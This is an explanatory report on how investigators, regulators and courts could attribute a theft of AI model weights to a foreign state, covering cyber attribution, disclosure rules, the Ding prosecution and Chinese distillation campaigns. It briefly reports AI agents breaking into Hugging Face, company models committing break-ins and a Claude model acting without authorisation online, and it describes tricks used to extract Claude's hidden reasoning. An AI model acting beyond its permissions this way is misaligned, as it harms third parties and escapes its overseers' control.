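Network monitoring also does nothing about copies that leave by another route, such as on a disk an employee carries out or from a backup held by a supplier. It offers little protection for research ideas. An alarm can show that data has left and which address received it without revealing who controls that address.

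### How investigators get from traces to a named state

To attribute an intrusion, investigators usually start by comparing the intruder's software, habits and working hours with those in earlier operations. A match suggests a known group, but hackers copy each other's tools and sometimes plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features associated with North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged at least one of them, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Human habits may also become less useful as clues when AI agents do more of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company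 could not say which model was behind it.

Investigators then look at infrastructure, meaning the servers, accounts and addresses that the intruder used. This kind of evidence linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and that its records contained the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies solved the case within about a day of OpenAI's first alert because the party responsible was willing to open its files, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

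Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message, a human source or access to the thief's own computers, may connect a group of hackers with the ministry that gives them orders. Infrastructure alone often cannot do this, since a server in China could be used by the state, a contractor, a local criminal or a foreigner who has hacked the server's owner.

US intelligence analysts then state how sure they are on two scales. One gives the probability that a judgement is right, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. The other rates their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the sources. A judgement can therefore be likely even when the evidence for it is weak. If the US agencies behind the distillation advisory used the probability scale when they wrote "Likely with Chinese government awareness", they put the chance that Beijing did not know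 at 20 to 45%.

Finally, political leaders decide whether to name the state responsible. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution depends partly on the political stakes, and that its quality depends on the investigators' time and skill and on the attacker's mistakes. Leaders also have to consider retaliation, trade talks and what an accusation would oblige them to do next. The time they take to decide varies a good deal.

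| Operation | When the public learned of it | When the US government formally named the state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
| WannaCry ransomware | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017 (North Korea) | 7 months |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 (Russia) | 4 months |
| Hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers | 2 March 2021 | 19 July 2021 (China) | 4½ months |

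The table includes only cases in which the government eventually named a state, so it makes attribution look more reliable than it is. Officials sometimes give a partial answer earlier, as they did in January 2021 when they called the SolarWinds hackers "likely Russian in origin". If news of a theft of weights leaked before the government named a culprit, four months or more of uncertainty would be normal, though the government could avoid that gap by keeping the theft secret until it had one to name.

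### The Sony Pictures attack

The Sony case shows that a government can quickly blame a state for a hack and that the attribution can be disputed long afterwards. On 24 November 2014, employees of the film studio found a threatening message on their screens from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The hackers had been inside the network for about two months. They erased data on thousands of computers and published unreleased films, private emails and employees' personal details. Suspicion fell on North Korea, which had complained about *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill its leader, Kim Jong Un. In mid-December the hackers threatened cinemas that planned to show the film, and Sony cancelled its release but later reversed the decision.

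On 19 December the FBI said it had enough information to conclude that the North Korean government was responsible. It gave three public reasons. The software that erased Sony's data shared code and methods with software the FBI had already traced to North Korea. Internet addresses written into the software had communicated with addresses linked to North Korea. The tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI added that it could not share everything it knew, because it had to protect its sources and methods.

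Many security experts were unconvinced. They pointed out that code circulates among hackers and that anyone can route an attack through somebody else's computer. The hackers' first known message had asked for money and did not mention the film. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said he was deeply sceptical. The security firm Norse suspected a small group that included a former Sony employee and presented its theory to the FBI, which did not change its view. The sceptics reasoned sensibly from the public evidence, but it was weaker than the government's.

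More of the evidence became public gradually. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the hackers had sometimes failed to disguise their location and had connected from IP addresses that only North Koreans used. Later that month, The New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010 and that what it saw there had helped to persuade President Obama that North Korea was responsible. The most detailed account came in September 2018, when prosecutors published a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. They used email and social media accounts, shared devices and North Korean IP addresses to link the Sony attack to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to WannaCry. No court has tested the evidence, because Park has never stood trial. But serious public doubt about North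 Korea's role had largely disappeared by the time the complaint was published, nearly four years after the attack.

The US government imposed new sanctions on North Korea on 2 January 2015, 39 days after the attack became public and before experts agreed on who was responsible. Politicians from both parties largely accepted the FBI's finding. By the standard used here, the attribution was probably clear enough within weeks. Disputes among specialists need not prevent a political response, as long as the main opposition party does not take them up.

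### Why the proof may stay secret

A state that learns how another government caught it can block that method in future. If the NSA had published in December 2014 what it saw inside North Korea's networks, the North Koreans would have looked for the NSA's access and probably removed it. A government can avoid this by announcing its conclusion and withholding the evidence. Sanctions and public accusations do not have to meet the standard of proof of a criminal trial. Allies can also examine the secret evidence and then endorse the finding, which makes the finding more credible to people who cannot see the evidence. The United Kingdom, the European Union and NATO all issued statements alongside the United States when it blamed China for the Exchange hack, though some were less direct than others.

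The problem would probably be worse for stolen weights. The most convincing evidence might come from seeing the model run on a foreign government's computers, but access to those computers is what an intelligence agency would least want to reveal. The government might therefore tell the public only that it had high confidence in its conclusion.

Sceptics would also have more to question than they did after the 2014 attack on Sony, which was obvious because the company's computers stopped working. After a theft of weights, the original model would still be there and work normally, so people could question whether the theft had happened. The accused country's developers could say they had built or distilled a similar model themselves. Some people might suspect the victim of seeking government protection from its competitors. A detailed statement from the victim would help, but its lawyers might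 advise against giving one.

### Who would have to disclose a theft

Several rules in the United States and the European Union deal with incidents of this kind, but they differ on whether the loss of the weights alone triggers a report. Only one normally leads to a public announcement.

| Rule or proposal | Is the theft reportable if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
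| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery | A state emergency office, in confidence |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office, in confidence |
| SEC incident rule | Yes, if it is material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes | 15 days after discovery | A government agency, in confidence |

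SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Its definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and their exfiltration (copying them out of a system), but only if death or bodily injury results. A foreign service that quietly copied a model and used it for espionage would normally cause neither, at least not in a way that anyone could trace. The law also requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, so a company could have to disclose its security measures without having to report a theft.

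The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed it. It lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious breach. This goes further than the AI Act, the law it helps companies follow, which defines a serious incident by the harm it causes to people, infrastructure, property or the environment. EU officials might therefore have a formal right to be told about the theft of an American model when no US agency did.

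The third rule was adopted in 2023 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It requires a listed company to publicly describe any material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The rule matters more than it did a year ago because, according to Constantin, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. A company whose main asset is its models would struggle to argue that losing one was immaterial. But the four-day deadline for disclosure starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay", and the notice does not have to say who was responsible.

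The Attorney General can also postpone the notice if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30 days and then, in extraordinary national security cases, another 60. The government could therefore delay a listed company's disclosure for about four months, and any extension beyond that would need the SEC's approval.

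F5, an American company whose equipment manages network traffic for large firms and government agencies, has used the exception. It learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers had been in its systems. They had taken source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in September, and F5 announced the breach on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. The company blamed a "nation-state" without naming one, but Bloomberg reported that people familiar with the investigation suspected China. If a listed developer's weights were stolen, it might well also disclose the theft late and in careful wording, leaving anonymous sources to name the suspected state.

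Other American rules add little. State data-breach laws protect personal information, and a company could lose its model's weights without exposing any. A 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents to CISA, but it lets the agency decide which companies must report and exempts the reports from public-records requests. Congress does not appear to have passed a general AI law in 2026 that would close the gap.

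Anthropic's June proposal (2026), intended mainly for the federal government, would make the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights reportable in itself. Developers would have to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it or having reason to believe it had occurred, and the agency could seek civil penalties if they failed to do so. The report would go to other federal agencies and the national laboratories, and it would be exempt from public-records laws. The proposal would make officials much more likely to learn of a theft but would do little to make it public. It would therefore do more to support a government response made without publicity than one that depends on public alarm.

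Companies already share some information voluntarily. Meserole says the Frontier Model Forum's six members have agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses, and that many developers have their own channels to the government. He asked Congress to clarify when information that companies volunteer might become public, which suggests that fear of exposure discourages sharing. He also advised building on existing channels as faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. His organisation does not lobby, but any new agency would oversee its members, so they have some interest in that conclusion.

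### What AI companies have disclosed so far

The record contains three kinds of incident that are easy to confuse: attacks by outsiders or employees, break-ins by security researchers, and unauthorised actions by the companies' own models.

OpenAI's handling of a 2023 breach is the clearest example of a company not publicly disclosing an intrusion. A hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about new technology. 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?* notes that the hacker did not reach the company's core code. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the FBI or the public because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and that no customer data had been lost. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner,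 then an OpenAI employee, had warned in a memo that the company's security might not keep out foreign intelligence services. OpenAI later dismissed him, and Digital Trends quotes a spokesperson as saying the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo.

OpenAI may have been right that no foreign state was involved in the hack, but it reached that judgement without help from the agency best placed to check it. Attribution is difficult even for governments with secret sources. If victims can make this judgement themselves and stay silent because of it, the authorities will probably never learn of some state operations.

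Anthropic's contractor incident became public sooner. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted the company that a few people working for its data-labelling suppliers had obtained an access key and were using its models without permission. The models included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access route had been open for several weeks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken any weights. The company disclosed the incident in its August risk report, about four months after the tip.

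Another case involved an employee. PCWPlus' *Vécépapírba csomagolt lehallgatókészüléket találtak az OpenAI vezetői tárgyalójában*, a Hungarian press report, describes a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in one of OpenAI's executive meeting rooms. It was found on 30 September 2026, two days after it was hidden. OpenAI used its own AI tools to identify the engineer who had probably put it there, informed the FBI and dismissed him. SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that he has been charged with secretly installing the device. The charge does not by itself implicate any government. Encouragingly, unlike in 2023, the company went to the FBI and the public knew within two weeks.

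Break-ins by security researchers are almost no guide to how quickly a company would catch an intruder who wanted to stay hidden, because the researchers want the company to know. Hacktron's entry into OpenAI's private code, for example, was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. International Business Times adds that the researchers found their first flaw on 23 July and that OpenAI eventually paid them $6,500. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September.

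The fullest disclosures concern incidents caused by the models themselves. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion on 16 July, within days of detecting it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, the day after it discovered the link, and published a detailed technical report in August. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models on 30 July, and Axios notes that Meta has reported something similar. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute described a separate case in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

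Companies now disclose more, and faster, than OpenAI did in 2023, but in most of the quick disclosures, silence would have been difficult. Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, and the hidden recorder led to an arrest. State attorneys general have since told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's has sent a subpoena. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for its own use, there would be no second victim to publish an account of the break-in, and the developer would have much more to lose by admitting it.

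## Court records from AI trade-secret prosecutions

Prosecutors must show their evidence to a jury and let the defence challenge it, whereas a government that blames a foreign state for a theft can withhold its best evidence. No American court appears to have tried anyone for stealing a frontier model's weights, but a court in San Francisco has tried a Google engineer who copied designs for the machines that train such models. In January 2026 the jury found that he had meant to help the Chinese government, but in August the judge ruled that the evidence could not support that finding.

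### The two offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the crimes of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, which both involve trade secrets. Information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it is valuable partly because competitors do not know it. Model weights would probably qualify. A developer can charge for access to a closed model largely because nobody else can run it, and few employees have permission to copy the weights. A defence lawyer might cite the developer's admissions about weak security, but reasonable measures need not be strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

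To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took or copied the secret without permission, meant someone other than the owner to profit from it, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage also requires a knowing theft, but instead of profit and harm to the owner, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, one of its agents or a "foreign instrumentality". Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes an instrumentality as any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government", so a state-owned company can qualify. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters.

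A criminal court normally comes closest to attributing a theft to a state in an economic espionage case, but the crime depends on what the thief intended or knew. Lawyers for the Google engineer Linwei Ding argued that he could not be guilty because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, holding that the law does not require the foreign government to be involved or the thief to have passed the secrets to anyone.

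An engineer could commit economic espionage to benefit a government that has never heard of him. A conviction alone would therefore not establish clear attribution, which requires that a state carried out or ordered the theft. An acquittal would not rule out state involvement either, because the thief might not have known who would use the files.

### How Ding copied the files and how Google found out

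Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of AI chips into a single supercomputer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that coordinates them, and a custom network card. A rival could use such documents to build a better machine for training models, but would still have to do the training.

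The Wire China reports that Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A Google security manager testified that the pasting removed information identifying Google as the source, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The uploads began on 21 May 2022, the month Ding spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup that soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. By the spring of 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

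In August 2022, before Ding had visited Rongshu's offices, the company's chairman asked him whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Trade-secret law also covers memorised secrets, but prosecutors would have had a much harder case without copied files.

In 2023 Ding left Rongshu, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator. That autumn he looked for customers and investors, some of them state-owned. He told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus also took part. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

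Google missed its first chance to catch Ding. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator called him on 8 December while he was in China, where it was one in the morning. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors said a former intern had scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices while Ding was away.

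On 29 December a tip alerted Google to Ding's activities in Beijing, where he had pitched Zhisuan to investors the month before. He claimed on one slide that he was among fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a computing platform. Investigators reviewed his activity logs, found hundreds of uploads and told the FBI within days. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024.

Google took more than 19 months to discover the copying, even though the thief was promoting his expertise on stage. A spy would presumably be more discreet. But a terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a notes app, so an insider stealing a model would need a method that developers are more likely to monitor.

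### The verdict and the acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. At the trial in January 2026, his lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, partly because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said he had never used, transferred or sold the material. The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts.

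The jury in the trial of former Google engineer Ding appears to have found only 15 of 112 alleged trade secrets proven. Jurors had to mark which documents they considered stolen trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying that they found the other 97 unproven. Trial reports mention only 105 documents, so the total of 112 may also include the seven trade-secret categories. The count comes from the defence, but its lawyers would have little to gain from misdescribing a verdict to the judge who received it. A single proven secret in a category could presumably support a conviction on that count.

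The espionage counts had a timing problem. Ding finished uploading the files by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies came mostly from September onwards. At a June hearing, prosecutors said a jury could infer that he had planned to work with state bodies all along, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he clearly wanted to work with those bodies. Judge Chhabria had already said in May that moving stolen files to another device was not a second theft, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. In June he added that prosecutors had not argued at trial that it was.

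On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found overwhelming evidence that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding intended to give officials the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He wrote that by late 2023 the evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

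A judge can overturn a jury in this way only if no rational juror could have convicted on the evidence. Chhabria's ruling is therefore a stronger criticism of the government's proof than a jury's not-guilty verdict would have been. It also shows that a clumsy thief can be hard to link to a state. Adams and Brown (2026) say in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. An insider who copies weights and approaches a foreign ministry months later might escape an espionage conviction for the same reason as Ding, even if the ministry obtained the model.

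On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

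The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Because the jury already convicted him, an appeals court could restore the espionage verdicts without another trial.

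### Why prosecutors often settle for theft

Economic espionage charges are rare, even in cases that officials present as part of a foreign threat. In 2021 MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018 and focused on Chinese espionage. Nineteen involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and only eight of those included a charge of economic espionage. This suggests that prosecutors are cautious about alleging a link to a government, though the figures cover a single programme and do not give a conviction rate for the offence.

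Prosecutors accused three Apple engineers, Xiaolang Zhang, Jizhong Chen and Weibao Wang, of taking documents from the company's self-driving car project. They charged all three with trade-secret theft rather than economic espionage, although Zhang had arranged to join a Chinese carmaker's American subsidiary and Wang flew to China after agents searched his home. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 and received 120 days in prison.

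In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers in San Jose with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors allege that the engineers stole processor secrets from Google and other technology companies and sent some to Iran. Sending files to a hostile country does not prove that the sender meant to help its government, though it may alarm the public.

Peter Williams's case is closer to a theft of weights because the buyer received working tools. Williams, an Australian, stole eight "zero-day exploits" from an American defence contractor and sold them to a Russian broker. These exploits are ways to attack software flaws that the maker has not fixed. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), the broker publicly advertises that it resells such tools to customers including the Russian government.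 Yet Williams pleaded guilty only to theft of trade secrets and received 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had little reason to try to prove more when they could get a long sentence without it.

### Two attempts to reach the state itself

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to prove a connection to a foreign state. The Pangang case began with Walter Liew, a California engineer who obtained secrets about making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, from employees of the chemical company DuPont. Sidley says he signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. The contracts showed who had bought the information, unlike the evidence of Ding's meetings with possible state partners.

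The companies themselves were much harder to prosecute. The Justice Department charged them in 2012, in the first such case against an enterprise owned by the Chinese government. They spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons, and twice claimed sovereign immunity before a federal appeals court. The court rejected the claim in 2021 because the Chinese state was not their direct majority owner, and again in 2025 because the companies had not shown that they did the work of a government agency. Prosecutors therefore had to show that the companies were instruments of the Chinese state while arguing that their ties to it were not close enough to give them immunity.

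The trial opened on 7 July 2026. On 13 July, 15 years after the case began, the Justice Department permanently dismissed the charges without giving a reason. Decades-old evidence, some of it in another country, may have contributed to the decision, but the dismissal does not show that the companies were innocent or that the government had lost interest in such cases.

A court tied a state much more firmly to an attempted theft in the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu had cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of aircraft engines. The company and the FBI found out, kept the contact going and lured him to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. Prosecutors could show jurors material from his phone backups. The jury convicted him of conspiracy and attempted economic espionage in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.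 The United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Attribution was unusually clear because Xu was an employee of the state and investigators caught him while he was still recruiting his source. A developer that learned of a theft only after losing its weights would have missed the chance to catch the recruiter in the act. Because the sting succeeded, GE suffered almost no measurable loss.

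### How courts put a price on a secret

American sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses. For a trade secret, a judge may estimate the loss from what the information cost to develop or from how much its value fell. When the owner keeps the original, the two methods can give very different results. For GPT-4, development cost would suggest a loss of tens of millions of dollars even if OpenAI had lost no customers. A court could use that figure in sentencing, but it would be a poor measure of how much the thief had gained or how much of its lead OpenAI had lost.

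The experts at Ding's trial disagreed in much the same way about the value of the documents. Bloomberg Government reports that, according to prosecutors, government experts had testified that the documents would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. Law360 reports that a defence expert said the documents would not allow anyone to replicate the technology and had minimal value to competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyer compared them to a single piece of a complex puzzle. The puzzle argument would be weaker for weights, because a model that runs can be tested and compared with rival models.

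The sums that appear in these cases measure different things.

| Defendant | What he took | Sum | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple car documents | $146,984 in restitution | 120 days |
| Linwei Ding | Designs for Google's AI supercomputers | Nearly $190,000 in restitution | A year less a day |
| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection technology | $77,408 in restitution | 46 months |
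| Peter Williams | Eight hacking tools | $35 million loss, according to prosecutors | 87 months |
| Walter Liew | A process for making white pigment | About $28 million in contracts | 15 years |

Gong received nearly four times Ding's prison term for a single count of theft, but paid less than half as much restitution. Restitution repays losses that a victim can document, and those may be small if nobody has used the secret. Ding's restitution is therefore a poor estimate of what the designs were worth to Google or to China.

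Higher courts sometimes reject a trial judge's estimate of the loss. In 2023 an appeals court upheld the economic espionage conviction of Xiaorong You, a chemist who had stolen formulas for coatings used inside drink cans, but threw out her 14-year sentence because the trial judge had miscalculated the loss. This happened even though the victims could say what the formulas had cost to develop. A court might eventually produce a figure for stolen weights that outsiders could check, but probably not while politicians were deciding how to respond.

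### Publicity without reorganisation

According to The Wire China, the Justice Department sought maximum publicity when it charged Ding, and the attorney general and the FBI director commented publicly. But a news conference arranged by prosecutors shows what officials consider important, and is weak evidence that voters were alarmed.

Such prosecutions can also divide the public. The Biden administration ended the China Initiative in 2022, after rights groups criticized a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360. After a theft of weights, a weak case against a Chinese-born employee could likewise shift some of the public debate from China's conduct to discrimination in the United States.

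The government still punished companies connected to Ding after losing the espionage counts. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities under a law that took effect in January 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) explains that the law requires the president to sanction foreign people and companies that he identifies as having knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. The theft must be reasonably likely to cause a significant threat to national security or the economy, or have materially contributed to one, but the law does not require anyone to put a dollar value on it.

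In 2024 the law firm Morgan Lewis noted that it was unclear how much proof the government would need to impose sanctions over trade-secret theft, or whether a court would first have to find that theft had occurred. The Ding sanctions do not settle this, because his theft convictions were still in place. They show that the government can punish foreign companies without proving a link to their home state. China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

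None of this moved legal authority between agencies. The closest thing to an institutional change was the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments that Adams and Brown date to February 2023, before Google had caught Ding. It coordinated people and powers that the two departments already had. Leaked documents on chip networks may be too technical to prompt a larger response, so the muted reaction is only limited evidence of how politicians would respond to the theft of a whole model.

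### Cases that never reach a jury

The cases that come to trial are a biased sample of thefts. They mostly involve insiders who left digital traces and were within reach of American police. State hackers can avoid trial by staying in their own countries, as the Chinese military officers indicted in 2014 have done. An employee who passes files to an intelligence service without being caught does not appear in court records.

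Secrecy keeps other cases out of court. A president can act on an intercepted message that gives him high confidence, but prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant has a right to challenge their evidence. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows judges to approve summaries in place of classified documents. If a judge decides that a summary is not enough for a fair trial, the government may have to reveal the original or drop the charge. It faced that risk when it prosecuted the nuclear scientist Wen Ho Lee. An intelligence service might prefer to let someone who stole weights go free rather than risk exposing its secrets.

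Trials are also slow. Two years passed between the search of Ding's home and the jury's verdict, and in October 2026 both sides were still appealing. A government that wanted to respond to a theft of weights while the public was paying attention would have to act long before a court could determine whether a foreign state was involved.

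## The campaigns to copy American models by distillation

The US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation without waiting for a court to rule. These campaigns are the closest recorded case to a state theft of weights, because foreign companies took AI abilities without permission, the victims discovered and counted the requests, and the government officially named the culprits. By early December 2026, the response consisted mostly of accusations, better defences at the AI companies, and bills that had not become law.

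### How a campaign works

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. It says Chinese developers that want to distill the model usually get access through proxy services known as "transfer stations". These services open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards, and stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use the model. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

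The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it gives the new model the steps to imitate as well as the result. Anthropic tries to hide the full text of Claude's reasoning and sends back only a coded reference to it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, saved those references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then converted the transcripts into training examples for its Qwen models.

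Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to harvest the traffic.

### From company complaints to an official accusation

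The campaigns go back to at least late 2024, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. OpenAI began complaining publicly in early 2025, but the subject drew much more attention in February 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Google gave an example involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

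On 23 April the White House science office published a memo by its director, Michael Kratsios, blaming "industrial-scale" campaigns on foreign entities based mainly in China. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

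Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, writing on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's new Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. The Treasury threatened sanctions. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Two days later Anthropic published its own findings on seven Chinese labs. Its list omitted StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime.

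The joint advisory came more than six months after the February disclosures. The US government took a similar time, seven months, to blame North Korea for WannaCry, but this time the victims had already publicly identified the companies the government named.

### What the accusers can prove

The accusers have the best evidence on who sent the requests, because a developer can see the accounts, the payment details and the text of everything that reaches its service. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but proxies make attribution harder. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to work out which traffic belonged to which company. Outsiders cannot check that work without the underlying records.

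Some evidence for these campaigns comes from outside the American companies and agencies. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The review found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals. This makes it hard to dismiss the campaigns as an invention of American companies seeking protection, but it does not confirm the figures for any one campaign.

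The accusation about Kimi K3 is less well supported. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. The September advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. But Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published in the same week, names only Opus models. Anthropic describes just one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.AI, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is on the public record.

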